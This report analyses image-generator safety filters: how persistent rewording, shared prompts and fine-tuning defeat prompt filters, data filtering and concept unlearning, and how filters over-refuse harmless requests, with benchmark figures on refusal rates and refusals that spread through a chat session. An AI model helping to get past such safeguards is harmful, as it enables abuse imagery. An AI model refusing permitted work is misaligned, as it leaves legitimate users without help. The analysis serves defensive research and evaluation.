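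The 0% result for one of the programs is based on about 375 pictures. If those were independent trials, a true success rate of up to about 0.8% could still plausibly have produced no successes. The strict filter's low threshold stopped the weaker attacks, but RISE, the strongest, still got through with about 4.75% of its prompts, a small but usable rate. A prompt counted as a success if Gemini judged that any of its three pictures was one.

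It also blocks more harmless pictures. The generator in this experiment was an open-weight model, but the result applies only where an operator, rather than the user, sets the threshold.

### What happens when users keep trying

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

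1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 20, this is 64%. The table shows how quickly the chance grows.

| Chance per try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 13% | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A better filter still makes a difference. If each try has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, a user needs 14 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 69 tries if the chance is 1%.

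In practice, repeating the same prompt helps less than the formula suggests because the tries are not independent. Some prompts work nearly every time and others never do. Mustafa and colleagues report that the best style of rewording succeeded 51.6% of the time with one picture per prompt. With four pictures per prompt, at least one succeeded for 71.5% of prompts, compared with the 94.5% expected if the pictures had been independent.

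The gap can be much larger. If a tenth of all prompts work half the time and the rest never work, the average success rate is 5%, as in the second row of the table. But a user who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 20 times has only a 10% chance of success, which is the chance of picking a prompt that can work.

Users who change their wording after each failure can do better than the formula. Even when a filter returns only "allowed" or "blocked", they can see whether the last change helped. Zhang and colleagues point out that search programs use these results to map the filter's boundary, and propose returning a picture with the harmful region edited out so that the user gets no clear refusal. On DALL·E 3, the success rate of the program RISE rose from 5.2% during the search to 13.3% with the approaches it had found.

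Mustafa and colleagues note that users also share successful wordings in online communities, so a newcomer may get past a filter on the first try because others have already done the trial and error. The operator of a hosted service can find a popular wording and block it for everyone, but a prompt filter that comes with a downloaded model stays the same unless the person running it installs an update.

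On a server, the operator can also limit the number of tries. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a probability q that the operator closes the account. The user then succeeds before losing the account with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 5% and q = 10%, this comes to 34%. If a better filter reduces p to 1%, it falls to 9%. Filtering and account bans reinforce each other, because a better filter makes users fail more often, and each failure can lead to a ban. The calculation assumes that a banned user cannot open another account, which is optimistic where registration requires only an email address.

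OpenAI says it sometimes suspends accounts when it detects continuing misuse related to biology, but its system card gives no rate for bans after sexual requests. RISE needed thousands of requests to each service, and an ordinary customer who sent that many suspicious prompts would risk losing the account long before finishing the search.

On a private machine, q is zero and the formula gives 100% for any p above zero. In practice some wordings will never work, but the user can keep trying others, limited only by time and electricity.

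### What "robust" can mean

When people ask plainly for prohibited pictures, a filter is robust if it blocks the request the first time. That is a realistic aim, and Mustafa and colleagues say that current systems typically block direct requests. It is realistic for an open-weight model too, as long as whoever runs it keeps the filter on. The useful measure is the share of plainly worded prohibited requests that produce a prohibited picture, which can't be determined from results with adversarial prompts.

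Every filter tested so far has failed at least once against persistent prompters. A hosted service can still be considered robust if most people run out of patience or accounts before they succeed, but a single attack success rate can't establish that. The operator would have to report how many users succeed within a stated number of attempts when they can adapt their wording, with people checking the images, and how many failed attempts it allows before closing an account. A private copy has no limit on attempts, so even a very low success rate per prompt only delays a patient user.

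People willing to alter the model or its software don't need clever wording to get past its filters, and only safeguards in the weights can still hinder them.

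## What protection survives when users can change the model itself?

Users can run a downloaded model without its prompt and output filters. *OPSD-Erase* points out that they can also leave out safety guidance, which steers each denoising step away from unsafe content without changing the weights. That leaves protection in the weights themselves, either because the model never learned to draw the prohibited subject or because its developer trained the ability out of it.

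Users can put a missing ability back by fine-tuning, so what matters is how much work that takes. Creţu and colleagues express the time a person needs as

t₁ + t₂ × Q

Here t₁ is the time spent altering the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of pictures needed for a good chance (95% in their tests) of getting the prohibited one. The operator of a hosted model tries to make Q very large, while the developer of an open-weight model has to make t₁ large, ideally close to the time it takes to train a model from scratch. Developers are far from that goal. Training the first Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of hours on graphics processors, but common ways of altering one take less than an hour on a processor anyone can rent cheaply.

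The formula describes a person working alone. Once somebody uploads an altered model, t₁ shrinks to the length of a download for everyone else.

### What Stability AI took out of Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The company trained it on a subset of LAION-5B, the dataset also used for the first versions, after removing adult content with an automatic classifier made by LAION.

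The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the decision on the chat platform Discord. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. A model that can draw both can combine them, so one had to be removed. Removing children instead would also have prevented that combination, but it would have left the model just as able to make sexual images of adults, including non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

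Many users saw the change as censorship. The Decoder reports complaints about artistic freedom and one community's plan to raise money for unrestricted models. Kamachee and colleagues quote forum users who call version 2.0 poor for celebrities, artists and explicit content. One wrote that people abandoned it because it could not produce anything explicit.

The data filter caused only some of this. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) reports Mostaque's explanation that the changes affecting artists and celebrities came from how the model processed text. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one from LAION. OpenAI's training data had contained many celebrities and artists, and LAION's did not, so familiar prompts stopped giving the same results. Users who felt that the company had damaged the model were reacting to both the filter and the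 new encoder.

Mostaque also told critics that they could fine-tune explicit content back in, and that adding something to a model is much easier than removing it. He meant this to reassure users, but the ease of adding the content back is also the main weakness of the safeguard.

In December 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.1, which it had trained further with a much looser filter on the training images. The filter discarded a picture only when the classifier was almost certain it was explicit. Creţu and colleagues note that researchers later got sexually explicit images out of the 2.x models.

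### Did the filter reduce explicit use?

Kamachee and colleagues compared the two generations on Civitai by searching for pictures under three explicit terms and counting the modified models, or variants, that the site classed as explicit. The table also shows the number of ordinary variants and how many times larger each 1.x figure is, both calculated from their figures.

| On Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | 1.x divided by 2.x |
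|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for explicit pictures | at least 179,345 | 128 | about 1,400 |
| Explicit variants | 37,075 | 186 | about 199 |
| Ordinary variants (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 81 |
| Explicit variants per ordinary variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | about 2.5 |

The first two rows mostly reflect how few people used the 2.x models for anything, so they make the filter look more effective than it was. People made about 81 times as many ordinary variants of the 1.x models as of the 2.x models, and a filter for sexual images does not directly explain that gap. If the number of explicit variants had followed each generation's general popularity, there would have been about 460 for 2.x, compared with the actual 186.

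The last row is fairer because it compares explicit variants with ordinary variants of the same generation. By that measure, explicit use was about two and a half times as common with the unfiltered models. The picture counts can't be corrected this way without a count of ordinary pictures, and they may include the same picture under more than one search term.

The counts are good evidence that filtering discouraged explicit use, but a poor guide to how much. Even the fairer measure may understate filtering's effect, since some people who would have made ordinary variants seem to have left because the model was bad at nudity. It may also overstate the effect, because the new text encoder made the model worse at celebrities, which would have put off people who wanted explicit pictures of them. The 2.x group also includes version 2.1, which had a looser filter. The counts cover explicit content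 of every kind, most of which may be lawful and consensual.

Reported filtering did far less to discourage users of Wan 2.1, an open video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to its technical report, Alibaba scored all the training data for explicit content and filtered it, but the report gives no details. Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless found that the Wan 2.x family was especially popular for explicit material. Among ten open video model families, it accounted for 62% of search hits for explicit models on Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models, compared with 41% of hits for ordinary ones. On the Reddit forums they searched, the shares were 40% and 16%. The shares were much closer for finished videos on Civitai, where Wan accounted for 94% of explicit videos and 91% of ordinary ones.

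Alibaba did not answer the researchers' questions, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its filter missed too much or users restored the ability by retraining the model. Retraining is plausible because Wan is so widely liked. People had less reason to retrain Stable Diffusion 2.0, since the unfiltered 1.x models were still available and many users preferred them.

### Removing pictures of children

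Before releasing LAION-5B in March 2022, LAION checked it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by matching pictures against digital fingerprints of known abuse images and by searching for keywords. Fingerprint matching only finds pictures that somebody has already catalogued. In December 2023, a study found CSAM that both checks had missed, and LAION published a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original for more than two years. Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it, and Kamachee and colleagues note that people still commonly use Stable Diffusion models trained on the original.

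Even a dataset free of CSAM would allow the combination that worried Mostaque, so the child-safety organisation Thorn, among others, recommends keeping children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Stability AI turned down this option in 2022. Creţu and colleagues tested how well it would work, choosing to filter out children rather than sexual content partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define.

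The best of more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a labelled sample, but also flagged 35% of the pictures without any. In a collection of billions, a 6% miss rate leaves millions of pictures of children in place.

The researchers then trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1.x design from scratch on two public collections of about 2.3 million and 34 million pictures. They trained on each collection once in full and once after filtering. The filter removed more than a quarter of each collection, but they estimate it left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller one and 519,000 in the larger.

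They used the harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, to measure how hard the combination had become to generate, and paid people to judge the pictures. With handwritten prompts, a user of the filtered models needed 12 pictures (smaller collection) or 9 (larger collection) for a 95% chance of at least one success. An automated search for better prompts cut these numbers to 9 and 7. If the attempts are independent, needing 12 pictures implies a success rate of about 22% per picture, so the filtering was no real obstacle.

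The children drawn by the filtered models looked about 15 years old on average, compared with about 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. This difference does little to prevent CSAM, which covers everyone under 18.

A short fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children then removed most of the remaining difference. The filtered model trained on the smaller collection needed one more picture than its unfiltered counterpart, and the filtered model trained on the larger collection needed no more. Personalisation, which teaches a model one person's face, worked about as well with filtering as without it, but this result is less certain because it rests on three child actors and five raters from the research team.

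Even perfect filtering of the training data protects a model only until someone fine-tunes it on the missing images. Creţu and colleagues tested this with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was released, so the model's training data could not have included it. No prompt the researchers tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, according to the one researcher who labelled them.

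Filtering the training data more drastically can stop users from getting the filtered content through prompts alone. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier research model whose developers removed every picture of a person from its training data and then could not get it to draw people at all, though few users would want a model with that limitation.

Using glasses as a stand-in for nudity limits what these results show about actual abuse material. Most of the test pictures show faces and clothed bodies, and nudity may be harder or easier than glasses for a model to combine with a child. The researchers could not check this because making such images is a crime. They also used much smaller image collections than commercial developers do, though they expect larger ones to make misuse easier because more pictures of children would get past the filters.

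Creţu and colleagues rate data filtering much lower than Kamachee and colleagues do, but the two teams measured different things. The experiments show what someone willing to fine-tune a model can do, which is relevant to CSAM because the people who make it already break the law and go to some trouble to do so. The Civitai counts reflect what a large number of users actually did. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make NCII are minors. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may well give up if the available model draws one badly, but that deterrent lasts only until someone else uploads a variant that draws it well.

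### Why concept removal comes undone

A developer who has already trained a model can try concept removal instead. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, describe the usual aim as finding weights θ that minimise

H(θ) + α · R(θ)

H measures how well the model can still draw the prohibited subject, R measures how far its other pictures have drifted from those of the original model, and α sets the balance between suppressing the subject and preserving the other pictures. Some methods fine-tune the image network, others fine-tune the text encoder, and others calculate new values for part of the network directly.

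Li, Gu and colleagues tested several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They gave each altered model sexual prompts from a standard collection and measured the share of pictures that the classifier NudeNet flagged. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless pictures, such as characters and art styles, for 200 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) and tested them again. The last row is their own method, ResAlign.

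| Model | Explicit pictures as altered | After harmless fine-tuning, dataset A | After harmless fine-tuning, dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

As this experiment shows, a person who teaches one of the older models a new painting style can accidentally undo much of its protection, and may then get explicit pictures without asking for them. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) had already reported this effect and warned that it also threatens companies that sell fine-tuning on their own servers, where customers never see the weights. Deliberate attacks are faster. According to Li, Gu and colleagues, earlier research showed that as few as 20 training steps on harmful pictures can largely restore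 what many of these methods removed.

One explanation is that a method may block the model's usual route to a concept without removing the concept itself, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes evidence of this. Other routes then remain open, and finding one can be a matter of luck. A prompt that gives a safe picture in the first test may produce the concept when the model starts from different random noise.

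Li, Gu and colleagues suggest another explanation. The formula above covers only whether the model is safe at θ, the altered model's weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance from θ, and if H changes steeply there, even a small, harmless change can produce a model that draws the prohibited subject well. They support this explanation with a mathematical approximation but present it only as a possible mechanism.

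### Defences that prepare for fine-tuning

ResAlign therefore adds a third term to the formula:

β · [ H(θ′) − H(θ) ]

where θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning and β sets how much this term counts. The developer fine-tunes the model in rehearsal, measures how much of the prohibited ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that less of it returns the next time.

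The rehearsals need to vary. When every rehearsal used the same data and settings, 18.3% of pictures were explicit after harmless fine-tuning on dataset A. Varying the data cut this to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well cut it to 1.9%.

These percentages depend on NudeNet, which missed many explicit pictures in the tests by Kharlapenko and colleagues. With a different classifier and different prompts, ResAlign's lead over ESD after fine-tuning on dataset B was much smaller, with 5.5% of pictures unsafe compared with 8.2% for ESD. Most tests stopped at 200 steps, and the longest ran to 500. ResAlign's share of explicit pictures rose as the fine-tuning data included more harmful pictures, though less than it did for the older methods. Li, Gu and colleagues doubt that perfect resistance is possible, because an attacker can always train the model to learn the lost ability as if it were new.

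*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to resist deliberate attackers. It is a form of immunisation, a family of methods meant to make a model bad at learning a prohibited subject. Training alternates between preserving the quality of ordinary pictures and making the model worse at removing noise from prohibited ones. The latter step also pushes the network's internal representations of prohibited pictures towards random noise, because a network that produces bad pictures can still hold useful information about the subject in its inner layers, and fine-tuning can use that information to recover the ability.

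To test GIFT on explicit content, Abdalla and colleagues took 40 pictures from one collection, used half to immunise Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned it on the other half. They checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The model still produced noise or failed images when asked for explicit content, and it could still learn a harmless subject. With ESD, which they also tested, explicit content quickly returned. IMMA, an earlier immunisation method, blocked explicit content but damaged the model's ability to learn anything else.

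Kamachee and colleagues cite the 2,500 steps as a sign that stronger safeguards are coming. The result is encouraging, but the test used only 20 attack pictures, and the main evidence is a set of sample pictures rather than a measured success rate. The attack pictures also came from the same collection as those used for the defence, so the defender knew unusually well what to expect. In a test with Van Gogh's style, GIFT blocked the style completely for only about 600 steps. After that, the model began to copy the pictures it was being trained on, although it still could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. Abdalla and colleagues immunised against one concept at a time and say that better methods of adapting models might get around the defence.

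How much does it matter that a defender knows what is coming? Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, examined this for four immunisation methods, including IMMA. They measured protection with the score

100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

where U₀ is how well an unprotected model learns the prohibited subject and U₁ is how well the immunised model learns it. A score of 0 means that immunisation made no difference, and a negative score means that the immunised model learned better than the unprotected one.

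The methods gave real protection when the fine-tuning matched what the defender had prepared for, but their scores dropped, often close to zero, when it differed in ordinary ways. The average score for a method that protects several art styles together fell from 20.8 to −5.3, while another method's score for one artist fell only from 37.2 to 31.9, even after several changes at once. Preparing the defence for a particular change did not restore the protection in the cases the researchers tried.

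The image-generation tests covered art styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, not sexual content, and included neither GIFT nor ResAlign. ResAlign may hold up better because its varied rehearsals address this weakness, but it has been tested mostly against harmless fine-tuning. GIFT has passed a test with explicit pictures, but only under conditions close to those it was built for. No defence has yet been shown to withstand a determined person who chooses both the training pictures and the settings.

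### Testing what users will actually run

Testing an open-weight model only with prompts misses what users can do by changing its weights. Kamachee and colleagues argue that altered versions account for much of the actual misuse, and found thousands of add-on files on Civitai that make video generators better at producing explicit content.

Testing only the released version can lead a developer to choose the safeguard that holds up worse after fine-tuning. In the experiment by Li, Gu and colleagues, AdvUnlearn at first produced 1.8% explicit pictures, against 6.8% for ESD. After fine-tuning on dataset B, AdvUnlearn produced 29.8%, against 22.1% for ESD.

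*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety methods, tests whether they still work after harmless fine-tuning and reports that they often break down. It scores a model on safety, faithfulness to the prompt, picture quality and robustness to fine-tuning, then combines the four with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one score is low. A model that scored 0.9 on three of them and 0.1 on robustness would get 0.30, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.70. But harmless fine-tuning is the easier half of the problem, and a benchmark limited to it can't show how a model responds to someone who wants the prohibited pictures.

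A fuller test would fine-tune the model on both harmful and harmless material, using data and settings that the defender did not use when preparing the safeguard. It would generate many images from each prompt, since one safe result may be luck. The testers would also fine-tune an unprotected model in the same way to measure how much the safeguard adds. The most useful result would be the time and money needed to restore the prohibited ability, compared with the time and money needed to train a new model. Kamachee and colleagues read reports from ten video developers, and none mentions any test after fine-tuning.

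Such a test can reveal a weak safeguard, but passing it doesn't prove that a safeguard is strong, because no tester can try every dataset and setting. Testers working on CSAM also have to use stand-ins, and nobody knows how closely these match the real subject. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that a developer could learn more by first letting outsiders fine-tune the model on the company's own server, watching what they do with it, and strengthening the safeguards while the developer still has the only copy.

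## What does filtering cost users with harmless aims?

Filters also block harmless requests. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave image generators harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, and the hosted services refused between 18.5% and 51.7% of them. On everyday creative tasks, the refusal rate can be below one in a thousand. Most of the burden falls on people whose legitimate work involves subjects close to prohibited ones.

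### What the threshold decides

A classifier gives some harmless pictures higher scores than some prohibited ones, so no blocking threshold separates the two perfectly. For example, it may score a medical illustration as more explicit than a dimly lit sexual image. A stricter threshold blocks more prohibited pictures but also more harmless ones. A developer needs a better classifier to reduce both errors at once.

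Two rates describe a filter at a given threshold: s, the share of prohibited requests it catches, and f, the share of harmless requests it blocks. They don't tell us how many of its blocks are correct, because that also depends on the base rate r, the share of all requests that are in fact prohibited. Out of N requests, r·N are prohibited, and the filter catches s·r·N of them. The remaining (1 − r)·N are harmless, and it blocks f·(1 − r)·N of those. Dividing the correct blocks by all blocks cancels N and gives the filter's precision:

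s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

Suppose 1% of requests are prohibited, and the filter catches 95% of those and blocks 2% of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it correctly blocks 95 and wrongly blocks 198, so about 68% of its blocks hit harmless requests. If 60% of requests are prohibited, the same filter correctly blocks 5,700 and wrongly blocks 80, and that share falls to about 1%.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless images, both on a public image service and at a hotline where staff sort through pictures that people have already reported. Harmless requests vastly outnumber prohibited ones on the public service, so most of what the filter flags there can be harmless, even if most of what it flags at the hotline is prohibited.

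The table adds a more lenient setting, which catches 80% of prohibited requests and blocks 0.3% of harmless ones. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Setting | Prohibited requests per 10,000 | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100 | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Strict | 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Lenient | 6,000 | 4,800 | 12 | 99.8% |
| Strict | 6,000 | 5,700 | 80 | 98.6% |

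With 100 prohibited requests, the strict setting catches 15 more of them and wrongly blocks 168 more harmless ones, about 11 for each extra catch. With 6,000 prohibited requests, it catches 900 more and wrongly blocks 68 more harmless ones.

Whether 11 wrongful blocks are too many depends on what the filter is meant to stop. If an operator considers letting a prohibited picture through k times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it should block any picture whose chance of being prohibited exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is about 9% for k = 10 and 0.1% for k = 1,000, where the operator would knowingly block many harmless pictures. An operator can reasonably choose k = 1,000 for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and k = 10 for mild nudity. The rule requires scores that match real probabilities, and a classifier's raw scores often do not.

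### A classifier for child abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects CSAM, including AI-made images, and offered it free to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated from user uploads that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse.

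A developer can reduce the number of flags by raising a classifier's threshold, but the classifier then misses more abuse. Here the two classifiers caught roughly the same amount of abuse, so the comparison is fair. Nearly all of the reduction came from harmless images, and wrongful flags must have fallen by about half or more. The comparison doesn't give precision, the share of flags that are correct, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to nearly 80%.

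Early users of the classifier reported absolute figures. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are hard to compare, because fal counted only the flags with the highest scores, and a company may not ban a user for every violation. A difference in base rates alone could also produce a gap this large. In the worked example, 72% of the strict filter's flags would be correct at a base rate of about 5%, and 25% at a base rate of 0.7%.

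OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier, with separate evaluations offline, on a fixed collection of labelled images, and online, on live traffic. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the card explains why precision can differ greatly between the two. One reason, which follows from the formula, is that precision falls when abusive images are rarer. If half the images in a test collection are abusive, the strict filter's precision is 98%, but in live traffic where one image in 1,000 is abusive, it is under 5%. A developer who chose the launch version on offline precision alone could overwhelm its reviewers with harmless pictures.

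The card also breaks down the results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images of children tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. ROOST adds that it was also weaker on images of the youngest children.

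These are false negatives, so they don't show whether the classifier wrongly flags harmless pictures of Black children more or less often. OpenAI could catch more of the missed images by lowering the classifier's threshold, but it would then flag more harmless pictures too. Better training data might narrow the gap without flagging more harmless pictures, although Rodriguez and colleagues note that OpenAI depends on other organisations for such data. They also say that other developers of these classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better.

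A wrongful flag for child sexual abuse material can harm a user much more than a blacked-out picture does. ROOST explains that organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports. After a false positive, a stranger may therefore examine someone's private family photograph. When OpenAI warns a ChatGPT user for trying to find abusive material, it also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

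### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Over-refusal is when a system rejects a request that poses no real risk. To measure it, Cheng and colleagues started with harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse. They had Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash turn these into image requests and write new ones about violence and discrimination. Gemini then discarded any prompts that seemed harmful. People who checked samples from each of the nine categories agreed that more than 92% of the prompts Gemini had passed were harmless. Finally, the researchers kept only the prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused in eight attempts.

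This left 4,600 prompts, of which the main test used 1,800. Gemini also wrote harmful counterparts, 1,785 of which passed the checks. In the table, a safe result means the system refused the harmful prompt or produced a picture that at least two of three automatic judges rated harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
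| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an added output filter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, through OpenAI's developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, at its strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Systems that were safer on harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two versions of DALL·E 3 show how much depends on the operator's choices. The researchers suspect that both used the same safety mechanisms, but that ChatGPT applied stricter policies because it serves a broader public.

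Some refusals of harmless prompts look avoidable, however. DALL·E 3 through the developer interface refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and was also safer on harmful ones. The difference is clearest for sexual content, where all four hosted systems refused at least 98.5% of harmful prompts, but refused anywhere from 34% (DALL·E 3 through the developer interface) to 68% (Imagen 3) of harmless ones. Imagen 3 refused only 1.5 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than DALL·E 3 did through that interface. Its extra strictness might still help against disguised requests, which the benchmark excluded.

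Stable Diffusion 3.5, the only open-weight model in the test, used the same kind of output filter as the original Stable Diffusion. The filter rarely inconvenienced anyone, but it also blocked very little. Most of the model's safe results were pictures that turned out harmless, not refusals. When the filter wrongly blocks an image on a private copy, the user loses little more than the time it takes to change a setting.

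Many wrongful refusals seem to depend on sensitive words more than on meaning. Among prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones and 67% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless ones and 58.4% of the harmful ones. In one pair, a prompt for a video-game scene about drug smuggling was refused, while a prompt for a realistic picture of smugglers was accepted.

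Cheng and colleagues also used Gemini to reword the harmless prompts to avoid refusals. On prompts related to illegal activities, this cut Imagen 3's refusal rate from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. On prompts related to sexual content, 66.2% kept their meaning, and Imagen 3 still refused 50.5%. A service that rewrites prompts without telling users can report fewer refusals while giving them pictures they didn't ask for.

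### Who gets blocked?

The OVERT percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause refusals. Human reviewers might also consider a few of the prompts harmful, and several of the systems tested now have successors.

*AtelierEval* (2026), which tests how well people and language models write image prompts, recorded refusals on expert-designed creative tasks. A prompt filter based on GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged two of 7,200 prompts, and one generator, Flux-Pro, refused five. These tasks stayed well within the usual content rules, so the results probably don't reflect how often artists who draw nudes are refused. OVERT is similarly unrepresentative of people who draw landscapes.

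An average can hide this difference. Suppose that 2% of a service's harmless requests involve sensitive subjects, and that its filter blocks 36% of those but only 0.07% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is then only about 0.8%, but more than 90% of the wrongful blocks fall on requests involving sensitive subjects.

That small group is likely to include artists who work with the nude, sex educators, and doctors who need pictures of breasts or genitals. Their prompts and images contain the words and body parts that filters look for, and a classifier often cannot tell an anatomical purpose from a sexual one. None of these benchmarks breaks down its results by profession, so there is no figure for how often a doctor or a sex educator gets blocked. Filters also block harmless pictures of people whose names or bodies a model wrongly associates with sex, as the Stable Diffusion filter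 did with pictures of Donald Trump.

Refusal rates for harmless prompts also vary with the subject. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence, against 15% for DALL·E 3 through the developer interface, so someone illustrating a history of warfare would have met far more refusals with FLUX1.1 Pro.

Game designers have the same problem with current models. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Across the models tested, trying again sometimes got past a refusal, and in other cases the researchers had to state that the content was fictional. Someone with a harmful aim can say this as easily as an honest designer can, so a filter that relaxes whenever a user gives a good reason is easier to evade.

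One refusal can also lead to others. *The Violation State* (2026) compared fresh chat sessions with sessions "contaminated" by an earlier problem involving real-estate photography and copyright. In 30 contaminated sessions, the assistant refused 116 of 120 later image requests, including every request for a coffee cup. In ten fresh sessions, it refused none of 40. The assistant refused all four requests in 26 of the 30 contaminated sessions, so the 120 requests are not independent evidence. But the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it means a single false positive can prevent someone from getting any pictures until they start a new conversation.

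Artists and educators who can run an open-weight model can avoid these problems by choosing a more lenient filter or none. That freedom is a benefit of open release, and it partly explains the anger when Stability AI removed adult images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, because switching off a filter can't restore what the model never learned.

### What filtered training data leaves out

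In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), OpenAI described using classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before training the model. It set strict thresholds, reasoning that it could teach the model more later but that making it forget would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy, as one would expect when strict filters are used to find something rare.

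The removals also changed how often women appeared. OpenAI trained one version of an earlier generator, GLIDE, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. When asked for a chief executive, the unfiltered version drew more men than women, but the filtered version drew almost only men.

To find out why, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of captions mentioning a woman to those mentioning a man fell by about 9%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same explanations.

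A 9% shift alone seems too small to explain why female executives nearly disappeared. The filters may have removed some kinds of pictures of women more than others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. Caption words are also only a rough measure of what the pictures show.

OpenAI's correction gave more weight to pictures that resembled the ones the filters had removed. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog picture twice during training restores the balance. For real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and weighted the picture by

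P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of having come from the unfiltered dataset, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would recognise broad kinds of picture without learning the filter's exact rule.

After the correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. A filtered model that OpenAI fine-tuned with the new weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples. But weighting can only amplify images that remain in the data, so it can't restore a subject such as breastfeeding if a filter removes every picture of it.

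Creţu and colleagues found a related problem when they filtered children out of training data. The models became worse at drawing child-related concepts or drew them differently. Someone illustrating a children's book would have this problem even with a private copy of the model, unless they fine-tuned it.

### The missing false positive rates

Few developers say how many harmless requests their filters block. OpenAI did for its GPT-4o image generator, both with and without refusals by the chat model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) details misses but gives no false positive rate. In standard mode, the prompt and image filters together caught 96.1% of the pictures that an automatic grader judged to violate policy. Without the prompt filter, that figure would have been 8.8 percentage points lower. We can't judge whether those extra catches were worth it without knowing how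 many harmless requests the prompt filter also blocked.

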